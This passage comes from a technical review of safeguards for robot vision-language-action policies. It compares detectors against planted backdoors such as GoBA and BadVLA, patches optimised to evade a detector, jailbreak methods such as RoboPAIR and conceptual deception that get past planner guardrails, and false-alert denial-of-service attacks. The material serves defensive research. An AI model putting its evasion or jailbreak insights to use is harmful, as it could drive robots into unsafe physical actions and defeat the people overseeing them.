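TrustVLA failed to detect the GoBA attack even when all tasks were familiar, so new tasks cannot explain the failure. It raised an alarm in 19% of attacked runs and 22% of normal ones, which means its alarms did not help distinguish the two.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, designed the detector around a pattern they had found in two backdoors, BadVLA and one called INFUSE. For each part of the image, the software adds up the evidence E that the policy's features give for all the tokens in its vocabulary. It then converts this total into an uncertainty

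u = V / (E + 2V),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In a normal scene, u varies from one part of the image to another. Suppose E is 2V in one place and 8V in another, so u is 0.25 and 0.10. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, u falls to 0.045 and 0.012, and the difference between the two places shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03. TrustVLA's score rises when uncertainty collapses in this way and when evidence builds up abnormally from layer to layer.

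After an alarm, the software covers small regions, each at most 6% of the image, until covering one brings the score back to normal. It then fills in that region to match its surroundings, and the policy continues with the repaired image.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms. Repairing the image raised task success under BadVLA from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the group of tasks. Fu and colleagues also trained two versions of BadVLA to keep the policy's features close to normal, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 runs of each.

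BadVLA may be an unusually easy target for such detectors. Its training is designed to separate the policy's features for triggered images from those for normal ones, whereas GoBA only adds altered demonstrations to the training data. The type of trigger seems to matter less. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, but TrustVLA also worked on a physical arm against a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple wooden block. In that test, TrustVLA raised success from 1 of 30 runs to 15 on one task and 24 on another, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers that leave the pattern they describe, which GoBA's apparently does not.

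### When the threshold is wrong

STRIP ranked GoBA runs almost equally well on the three training tasks and the seven new ones, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.94. But on the new tasks, its detection rate fell from 80% to 4% and its false-alarm rate fell from 3% to zero, so the threshold set on the training tasks was far too high for the new ones.

Other detectors also missed many attacks despite high AUROCs. FIPER had an AUROC of 0.96 on DropVLA but detected only 26% of attacks. TMT's AUROC on DropVLA rounded to 1.000, so some threshold would have separated the attacked runs from the normal ones almost perfectly, but the threshold it used missed about a quarter of the attacks.

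This is the easiest kind of failure to repair, because engineers can recalibrate with normal runs of the new task and don't need examples of the attack. Fu and colleagues set TrustVLA's threshold from small random samples of normal cases and measured the false-alarm rate on other normal cases. It was 17% with 5 cases, 10% with 10, 4.5% with 20 and 2.5% with 40. These rates are close to 1/(n + 1), the rate that the ranking argument of conformal prediction gives when the threshold is the highest of n normal scores. TrustVLA detected every attack in this test at each sample size, but its score responds strongly to both of the attacks used.

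### When harmless work looks stranger than an attack

An AUROC near zero means normal runs almost always score higher than attacked ones. On familiar tasks, RND usually scored GoBA runs above normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.97. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.19, and it raised an alarm in 37% of normal runs but only 1% of attacked ones. FIPER's AUROC on BadVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.00. Lowering the threshold would not help here, because the filter would stop more normal runs before it caught the attacks.

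The normal and attacked runs in this test came from the same new tasks, so the attack must have made the robot's behaviour resemble the training data more closely. This may be because a normal run of a new task takes the arm to places absent from that data. An attacked robot may never reach those places, or it may repeat the same movement toward the attacker's object in every task.

Deep SVDD's results on GoBA also suggest that a detector can respond to the task instead of the attack. It raised an alarm in 42.86% of attacked runs and the same share of normal runs. That is about three sevenths, the rate it would have if it flagged every run of three tasks and no run of the other four.

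A low AUROC doesn't always come from new tasks. DUP-MS had an AUROC of 0.00 on BadVLA even when all tasks were familiar, so the attack itself lowered the attacked runs' scores. An alarm for unusually low scores would have caught these runs, but engineers would have needed to anticipate an attack that makes the policy's features look more normal than usual. Reversing the score would fail on GoBA, where attacked runs scored higher than normal ones.

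New tasks reduce detection less for some detectors and disturbances than for others. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested a score that estimates the robot's progress on its task, using added noise rather than attacks. The AUROC was 0.91 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones.

### Other policies and a physical arm

The researchers repeated the GoBA test on two other policies in simulation and on a physical arm controlled by π0.5. The arm had four pick-and-place tasks, two for training the detectors and two for testing them. In one example, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but the presence of an eggplant made it move a knife to the middle of the workspace. Each cell gives the percentage of attacked runs detected and the percentage of normal runs with a false alarm, again on new tasks.

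| Detector | OpenVLA-OFT | VLA-Adapter | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 83 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| RND | 1 / 37 | 6 / 49 | 0 / 25 | 100 / 0 |
| FIPER | 5 / 1 | 31 / 8 | 87 / 8 | 100 / 27 |
| ReDiffuser | 15 / 0 | 80 / 1 | 14 / 7 | 100 / 17 |
| DUP-MS | 5 / 0 | 67 / 6 | 62 / 13 | 100 / 67 |
| TrustVLA | 18 / 51 | 50 / 50 | 16 / 42 | 0 / 8 |

Under the same attack, the best alternative to TMT differs by policy. FIPER came within a percentage point of TMT's detection rate on the simulated π0.5, and ReDiffuser was close behind TMT on VLA-Adapter.

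On the physical arm, RND matched TMT, catching every attack without a false alarm, although it had detected none of the attacks on the same type of policy in simulation. The four physical tasks were probably similar enough that the new ones did not register as unusual, while moving a knife to the middle of the workspace did. A detector as simple as RND may therefore be enough for a robot that does a narrow range of tasks, at least against an attack that takes the arm somewhere unusual.

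The physical test was small. Its percentages are consistent with 60 normal and 60 attacked runs. Even if the runs were independent, a detector with no false alarms in 60 normal runs could have a true false-alarm rate of almost 5%. More runs of the same two tasks would show little about how the detectors perform on other tasks. The simulated tests have a similar limit, because their hundreds of runs came from at most seven new tasks.

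### How far TMT's own results go

On new tasks, TMT's success against GoBA and DropVLA came almost entirely from its layer branch. The token branch alone detected 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15% of DropVLA runs, compared with 95% and 100% when all tasks were familiar.

However, TMT had already set up the layer branch using an earlier attack with the same backdoor when it was tested on new tasks. This branch monitors only one step between neighbouring layers, which TMT selects after the token branch has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layer errors have confirmed it. If the first GoBA attack came during an unfamiliar task, TMT would have no step selected, and the token branch would probably miss the attack. Each policy tested also had only one backdoor, so it is unclear whether a step selected after one attack would reveal a different backdoor.

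The comparison may favour TMT for other reasons. The paper describes it as post hoc, so the researchers did not plan it before seeing results, and their choices could have helped their own method. They also adapted the rival detectors themselves, including four from work on image or language models. The detectors' false-alarm rates differed too. On GoBA, TMT interrupted 8.6% of normal runs and ReDiffuser 0.3%, so ReDiffuser would have caught more attacks with a threshold that allowed as many false alarms as TMT's. But the threshold explains only part of the difference, because ReDiffuser's AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was 0.63, against 0.98 for TMT.

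A run also counts as detected no matter when the alarm comes. For DropVLA, TMT's alarms came an average of 5.7 planning steps after the trigger, and FIPER's came an average of 49 steps after it. Since DropVLA can open the gripper within 50 milliseconds, many of these alarms were probably too late to prevent the first drop. For GoBA, TMT's alarms came after only 0.3 steps on average, which could leave time to stop the robot before it reached the wrong object.

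A timely alarm helps only if the response to it does more good than harm. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors together with the interventions they trigger, using 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations. Some monitors scored well on detection and timing, but acting on their alarms was not worthwhile once the evaluation included false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening.

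If engineers can reproduce the trigger after an incident, they may be able to remove the backdoor. In a second experiment, TMT recorded the actions of a frozen copy of the compromised policy on images without the trigger, then trained another copy to produce the same actions whether or not the trigger was visible. Task success with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92% and 96%, and success without it changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points.

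### Guardrails that check instructions and plans

Detection rates vary just as much for guardrails that check a robot's instructions and plans. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested six of them in October 2026, using simulated homes where a language model turned each instruction into a sequence of skills from a list of 17. The benchmark doesn't involve motor tokens or arm movements, so its numbers don't apply directly to action filters.

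The researchers used 300 harmful instructions, covering hazards such as fire and poisoning, and 300 harmless ones. They combined the harmful instructions with five attacks meant to bypass the language model's refusals. Conceptual deception makes a harmful act sound harmless, contextual jailbreak adds an invented setting, and safety misalignment exploits models that refuse in words but still plan the action. POEX and RoboPAIR search automatically for effective wording.

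Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, and MADRA has several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. RoboGuard checks the plan against rules in temporal logic, and AgentSpec compares each skill with written rules just before the robot carries it out. RoboSafe also checks each skill, but uses a language model to work out the rules. The table shows the share of harmful episodes in which each guardrail never intervened, with GPT-4o as the planner. In these tests, the two classifiers checked only the text of the instruction, before any planning.

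| Guardrail | Conceptual deception | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | POEX | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 67% | 38% | 24% | 56% | 15% |
| EMBGuard | 35% | 29% | 8% | 29% | 65% |
| MADRA | 27% | 30% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| RoboGuard | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% | 87% |
| AgentSpec | 83% | 80% | 81% | 79% | 79% |
| RoboSafe | 6% | 6% | 17% | 4% | 4% |

EMBGuard missed 8% of safety misalignment attacks but 65% of RoboPAIR attacks. Llama Guard did best against RoboPAIR and worst against conceptual deception. An engineer who tested only with RoboPAIR would choose Llama Guard over EMBGuard, even though EMBGuard did better against each of the other four attacks.

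Miss rates also depend on the planning model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o as the planner, MADRA's miss rate rose from 23% to 74% for RoboPAIR and from 30% to 61% for contextual jailbreak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks had adapted their wording to the new planner. That could explain the result for RoboPAIR, but contextual jailbreak is a fixed template, and the two classifiers' miss rates for it hardly changed. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the language model that MADRA itself used.

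Attacks bypassed RoboGuard and AgentSpec in about 80% of episodes. Such guardrails cover only hazards that someone has written a rule for, and the software also has to recognise those hazards in a plan.

Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboJailBench* that RoboGuard can fail to recognize a dangerous instruction because it can lose words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translates the instruction into a formal plan. Those words may be the only sign of danger.

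Some missed attacks caused no harm, since the robot often failed to carry out the plan. Without a guardrail, 48% of attacks led to the harmful result. AgentSpec lowered this to 36%, close to the 38% expected if it stopped a fifth of the attacks and had no effect on the rest. RoboGuard lowered it to 24%, a much larger drop than its interventions alone would explain. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again. But by their definition, RoboGuard never intervened in the episodes it missed, so it may have changed some plans in ways that weren't counted as interventions.

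RoboGuard's developers reported much better results than two other studies did. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested RoboGuard against RoboPAIR on a wheeled robot and in simulation, where it cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 29% of RoboPAIR attacks caused harm despite RoboGuard. On the instructions that Yeke and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, but conceptual deception still succeeded 94% of the time. The three studies measured success differently, and Yeke and colleagues only asked a model whether it would accept an instruction for a still image. Even so, RoboGuard's results in the setting its developers wrote the rules for were a poor guide to its results in the other two.

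RoboSafe intervened in 93% of attacked episodes on average, but also in 91% of harmless ones. A guardrail that stopped nine out of ten episodes at random would have done almost as well, although RoboSafe appears to be by far the best in the table above. Task completion on harmless instructions fell from 65% without a guardrail to 11% with RoboSafe. The next table gives averages over all five attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Its last column subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a guardrail that intervened at random would score zero.

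| Guardrail | Miss rate | Attacks that caused harm | False-alarm rate | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | – | – |
| Llama Guard, checking instructions | 40% | 18% | 3% | 57 points |
| EMBGuard, checking instructions | 32% | 17% | 18% | 50 points |
| MADRA | 48% | 25% | 6% | 46 points |
| Llama Guard, checking plans | 48% | 20% | 18% | 33 points |
| EMBGuard, checking plans | 40% | 18% | 27% | 33 points |
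| AgentSpec | 80% | 32% | 4% | 16 points |
| RoboGuard | 93% | 24% | 3% | 4 points |
| RoboSafe | 23% | 15% | 75% | 3 points |

The last column suggests that RoboSafe's miss rate is low because it flags almost everything. This is a simpler explanation than the one Wang and colleagues give, that RoboSafe checks each skill just before execution, when the robot's situation is known in detail.

Giving the classifiers the camera image as well as the text made them miss more attacks. With GPT-4o as the planner, the average miss rate for checks on instructions rose from 40% to 54% for Llama Guard and from 33% to 64% for EMBGuard. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary household scenes distract the classifiers from the dangerous instruction. But false alarms in checks on plans fell from 22% to 12% for Llama Guard and from 31% to 19% for EMBGuard. The image may have made the classifiers worse at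 recognising danger, or just less likely to raise an alarm, which a new threshold could correct. The benchmark doesn't report AUROCs, which would help show which explanation is right.

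## Adding other evidence and layers to the action filter

A filter that receives only actions cannot distinguish a cup that belongs on the stove from one that an attack sent there, because the movements are the same. Camera images, joint readings and the policy's internal features can resolve some of these cases, but using each one requires a new assumption, usually that the attacker hasn't changed that evidence too.

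### Checking images, joint readings and actions against each other

When a robot arm moves 5 cm to the left, the commands specify that movement, the joint sensors measure it, and the gripper shifts in the camera image. An attack that changes only one of these creates a mismatch with the other two. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such mismatches to protect the policy π0 without retraining it.

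ActFovea uses the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image, and recent actions to calculate where it should move next. It compares both predictions with the motion in the camera images and checks whether the images are old or repeated. Its response depends on the kind of mismatch. For example, it shifts late images to match the arm's current position, and it shortens or shrinks movements that drift.

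If a pattern suddenly covers part of the picture, the software compares the first affected image with an earlier clean one. This gives an estimate of the pattern and its opacity α, from which it recovers each pixel:

original = (observed − α · pattern) / (1 − α).

If the observed value is 150, the pattern's value is 200 and α is 0.5, then the original value was 100. Next, the policy computes a new chunk from the repaired image, and ActFovea checks that chunk's direction, size and smoothness before the robot carries it out.

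Yu and colleagues compared ActFovea with three simpler safeguards on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each combination. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task.

| Safeguard | No disturbance | Visual overlay | Action drift | Visual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 49.3 | 83.1 | 76.2 |
| Clipping and smoothing actions | 82.2 | 30.9 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
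| Replanning more often | 91.7 | 32.4 | 89.9 | 70.7 |
| Holding still while images are stale | 93.1 | 48.5 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 86.0 |

ActFovea gained 41 percentage points under overlays, 7 under drift and 9.8 under delay. More frequent replanning worked almost as well against drift, but it made overlays more harmful.

The overlay test suited the repair method because the pattern was a fixed checkerboard that appeared after a clean start, so the software always had a clean image for comparison. It would not have one if a patch were already in view when the robot started. The formula also can't recover anything behind an opaque sticker, because α is then 1. When Yu and colleagues removed the set of repaired images, success under overlays fell to 16%. It was 49.3% without any safeguard, so a detector can make performance worse if the response to a detected problem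 is poor.

The drift was also much milder than the one in *SilentDrift*, which made π0 fail at most of its tasks. ActFovea's check of each chunk leaves out the gripper command, so it would probably miss an attack that only opens the gripper too early. Yu and colleagues' threat model excludes disturbances introduced after ActFovea's interface with the policy, such as changes to commands on their way to the motors.

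### Comparing joint readings with the policy's visual features

Some adversarial patches disrupt a policy on many tasks, including tasks the attacker didn't use to develop them. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) found that these patches distort how the policy's visual features represent the robot. Some patches produce features that resemble a second robot, while others weaken the features of the real one. Proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joints, doesn't depend on the camera, so a patch cannot change it.

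The detector first uses the joint readings, a 3D model of the robot and the camera's known position to calculate which parts of the image should contain the wrist and gripper. It then compares the visual features of each image region with those typical of the robot and of the background. This gives every region k a weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. If d_k is the distance from region k to the nearest region that should contain the robot, then

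score = √(Σ w_k · d_k²).

If 90% of the weight falls on the real arm and 10% on a patch eight regions away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. If all the weight falls on the real arm, the score is zero.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold without any attack data. They added patches of random noise to clean images and chose a threshold that fewer than 5% of these images exceeded. The detector then caught 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images.

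The joint readings helped most when the picture contained nothing odd. In one test, the researchers added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the scene. On OpenVLA, the best image-only detector had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the new detector. Against ordinary patches on π0, one image-only detector did slightly better than the new one.

After an alarm, the software masks the image regions that contribute most to the score until the score falls below the threshold. The attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in every group of tasks. The defence raised it to between 40% and 75%, compared with 53% to 78% without an attack. On a physical arm, a patch lowered success from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed the task in 16 of them.

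Task success without an attack changed by at most 3 percentage points, because masking a few regions after a false alarm does little harm. If the robot instead stopped at every alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per image would interrupt many episodes.

The method also depends on an accurate camera position. On OpenVLA, the detector distinguished a camera rotated by only 3 degrees from a correctly placed one with an AUROC of 0.85. This is useful for finding a camera that someone has bumped, but a bumped camera can also look like an attack.

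### An attacker who knows the detector

Wang and colleagues also tested their detector against an adaptive attack. They optimised patches to disrupt OpenVLA while keeping the detector's score low, and varied how much weight the optimisation gave to evasion. With a low weight, the patches still disrupted the robot, but the detector caught them. Raising the weight made them hard to detect but reduced their effect to nearly that of a random noise patch. A second version of the attack, designed to leave the robot's visual features unchanged, lost its effect in the same way.

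These results suggest that this kind of patch works largely by distorting the robot's representation, so an attacker can't easily hide the distortion without weakening the attack. This detector has stronger support than most detectors for robot policies, since many papers test only attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

However, the test covered only two variants of one attack, on one policy and one group of simulated tasks. Even if one search method finds no patch that is both harmful and hard to detect, another might. The attack also aimed to make the robot's movements as wrong as possible. An attacker who wants the robot to pick up a knife instead of a spoon could change how the policy represents those objects without changing how it represents the robot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't cover such attacks. It would probably also miss a backdoor such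 as GoBA, whose trigger is an ordinary box that need not affect how the policy represents the arm.

### Traces of a patch inside the policy

Another defence looks for the patch in the policy's internal features. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. They switched a patch on and off during simulated runs and picked the feature that followed it most closely. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, estimates from the internal vectors whether a patch is present. If it raises an alarm, the software weakens the feature:

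new vector = vector − λ · z · d,

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction and λ sets the strength.

For π0.5, the probe detected the patch 82% to 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, out of 500 per setting, for π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller policy.

| Policy | Times the patch appeared | No defence | Weakened after alarms | Always weakened |
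|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5 | 10 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| SmolVLA | 3 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Chance could explain all the gains under attack except the 6.4-point gain for π0.5 with ten appearances. Better detection would not have helped much in that case, because the weak point was the repair. Even when the researchers gave the software the exact times the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded in only 29.2% of those runs. Permanently suppressing the feature caused large losses even without an attack, so the policy evidently needs this feature, or others that overlap with it, for normal work.

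The defence also assumes that a new patch will affect the policy's internal features in the same way as known patches. Horiba and colleagues used one patch per policy, always from the same attack method, and left unseen attacks to future work. TMT also monitors internal features, but it avoids this assumption by learning only from runs without a trigger.

### Layers that work at different speeds

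None of these checks covers every attack, so many researchers propose using several. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

Speed largely determines where each check belongs. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes that checks at the rate of motor commands have to be cheap and fixed in advance. Slower judgments by a large model can wait if the fast layer keeps the robot safe in the meantime. A layered filter might look like this:

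| Layer | Evidence | When it runs | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Joint and distance sensors | Before every command | Prevents excessive speed and movement outside the workspace |
| Statistical alarm | Images, joint readings, internal features | Before every chunk | Detects some patches, drift and stale images |
| Check of meaning | Instruction, scene and plan | Before the robot commits to a plan | Detects a wrong object or destination |
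| Fallback | A few trusted sensors | After an alarm | Brings the robot to a safe state |

*PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a working version of the first layer. Its software rejects malformed numbers and checks each command against limits on position, speed, acceleration and duration. The robot keeps its own joint limits, watchdog timers and hardware emergency stop, so an error in the software check doesn't remove all protection.

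In the example of the plastic cup and the hot stove, the motion is within its limits, and the images and joint readings agree, so the first two layers let the motion through. A check of meaning can compare the destination with the instruction. The sideways movement takes two seconds, so a check that finishes in one second can stop the robot before it opens the gripper. The general-purpose models in the *WAtcher* tests are far too slow for this unless the robot waits for the result.

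A semantic check is too slow to respond if the gripper opens in mid-air. The fast layer needs its own rule for this case, or the robot must get approval before each release.

### Why layers can fail together

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful cases, and the robot stops if either one raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they always miss the same cases, the second layer adds nothing and the combined miss rate is still 5%. Between these extremes,

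combined miss rate = m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

where m is each layer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.3, the combined rate is about 1.7%, almost seven times the rate for independent layers.

A second layer whose errors are independent of the first's catches more attacks, but it also interrupts more normal work. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of 5% and either can stop the robot, the robot stops in 9.75% of harmless cases when the false alarms are independent and in 5% when they always coincide.

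Engineers can't safely estimate ρ from ordinary failures alone, because an attack may target something the layers share. A patch in front of the only camera can affect the policy, the software that locates obstacles and the semantic check at once. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar failure without an attacker, where one outdated estimate of the robot's surroundings misleads both the planner and the filter. The fallback can fail for the same reason.

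Using a different model for each layer may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that large models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. A guard model from one company may therefore misjudge the same scenes as another company's policy. They call for ways to measure this dependence between models.

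Separate sensors offer clearer independence. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes FEARL, in which a network with only two layers of 32 units chooses the final action from sensor measurements and a short list of numbers supplied by the large model. In simulated indoor navigation with the policy SmolVLA, verification software certified 91.2% of the possible inputs as safe, allowing an error rate of at most 0.5% within that region. The certificate covers every value the large model could supply, so it doesn't depend on whether an attack has misled that model. A runtime check covers the remaining inputs.

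ActFovea and the detector by Wang, Li and Xu compare camera images with joint readings, so an attacker would have to change both consistently. That may be difficult with a sticker, but it is easier if the policy runs on a remote server and the attacker controls the connection, since images and joint readings may travel together. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could spoof sensor data on such connections, and suggest hardware that authenticates the data.

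### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is only useful if the robot has a safer action to take. One common solution, which *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces to the Simplex architecture, is to let a well-tested controller override a more capable but less verified one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that such a system needs a defined operating region and exact conditions for switching controllers, and that systems built on foundation models typically lack both.

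The simplest fallback is to stop, and sometimes it is the only one possible. Yu and colleagues tested a disturbance that repeated one old image until the end of the episode. Without a safeguard, π0 failed in 97% of 2,000 episodes. ActFovea completed none of the tasks, but it brought the robot to a controlled stop in every episode, after two more small movements on average. When ActFovea's stopping function was switched off, the robot made about 259 movements after detection.

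A moving robot also needs room to stop. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Barak Or (2026), the founder of a company called STATE16, gives the usual calculation:

stopping distance = v · τ + v² / (2a) + margin,

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. For a warehouse robot at 1.2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance is 0.95 metres. If a slow check delays braking by another half second, it becomes 1.55 metres. With only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor, the robot could travel at about 1 metre a second without the extra delay, but only about 0.6 with it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for monitors that diagnose failures, since the time this takes may cause the collision they are meant to prevent.

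Stopping can also leave a hazard in place. In a hypothetical case from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A simple rule about hot objects near children could make the robot stop with the pan still in its gripper. They propose that the semantic check instead send the fast layer a larger safety distance, such as 1 metre rather than 0.3. The robot would then slow down, go around the child and put the pan somewhere farther away. This works only if the robot can still locate the child reliably. According to *Physical AI*, putting down a carried mug also requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. A camera fault could make either uncertain.

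### What interventions cost

Even rare interventions can prevent a robot from finishing its task. In the indoor navigation test with SmolVLA, FEARL's runtime check changed 1.13% of the robot's actions. It reduced the rate of safety violations from 2.7% to zero, but task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. With a different controller, the check changed 0.12% of actions and success fell by less than 2 percentage points. On a physical robot, success was 61.1% over 18 episodes with or without the check, while collisions fell from 27.8% of episodes to none.

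Kim and colleagues warn that if several cautious layers each apply their strictest standard separately, the robot may reject workable plans and stop unnecessarily. Sinha and colleagues note that too many requests for help can overwhelm human operators. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations report the safety gain together with normal task success, delay, the frequency of interventions and how often the robot recovers.

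An attacker may also trigger the safeguards deliberately. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied false safety alerts that reach a language model through the robot's microphone. In simulated household scenes, these alerts could make the model stop the robot or abandon useful work, with success rates of up to 98.3%. The researchers tried seven sets of defensive instructions on four models, and every set that reduced the attack's success also made the model respond less to real hazards. Some models stopped the robot less often but kept acknowledging alerts or calling for help, which also interrupted the task.

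These tests covered language models' decisions, not motor commands or moving robots. But any filter that stops a robot based on evidence an attacker can fake has the same weakness. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that even a legitimate extra task can lead a humanoid robot into a situation where its safety filter blocks the original task.

A graded response could limit the damage. An unconfirmed alert could make the robot slow down while it checks another sensor, and confirmed danger could make it stop. But checking takes time, and a person caught by the arm needs an immediate response. An emergency stop button should therefore still stop the robot immediately, without confirmation, even though someone could misuse it.

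### Separate guardrails or a safer policy

Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open-ended environments need a separate guardrail. A policy trained to behave safely can still fail in an unfamiliar situation, and without an outside check nothing stops the unsafe action from reaching the motors. Engineers can also test and update a separate guardrail without retraining the policy. Kim and colleagues want every command to pass through the guardrail, which should share neither parameters nor training objectives with the policy.

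The opposing view is that safety should be trained into the policy itself. This training can reduce the number of dangerous actions a filter has to catch. In the simulated-home tests of feasible-future decoding, policies trained for safety had 76% to 86% lower safety costs than policies trained only to succeed, before any filter intervened. A safer policy can also choose a good action from the start, while a filter may replace a dangerous action with one that leaves the task unfinished.

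Sinha and colleagues take a position between these views. They want safety to shape a robot's data, training and hardware, rather than being added once the robot is capable, with guardrails as a final, complementary layer. They also warn that components in a modular design may misinterpret each other's data or receive it at the wrong time, causing failures that no component would cause alone. A second difficulty is that a guardrail for a robot that can do almost anything needs an equally broad understanding of safety. Such a guardrail would probably have to be a large model itself, which brings back the problem of shared failures.

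FEARL combines the two approaches by making a small, verifiable network part of the policy. But it can verify only rules about quantities its safety sensors measure, so it can keep a robot away from a wall but can't determine whether a glass is too close to the edge of a table.

The case for separating safety checks from the policy is strongest when the policy may be under attack. Safety training offers little protection if someone later plants a backdoor, and a backdoored policy is unreliable at checking its own actions. A separate speed limit still works. The case is weaker for checks of meaning, where separate guardrails such as RoboSafe also perform poorly. Kim and colleagues support their broader claim with reasoning and imagined scenarios, not with a test of their complete design against a policy trained for safety.
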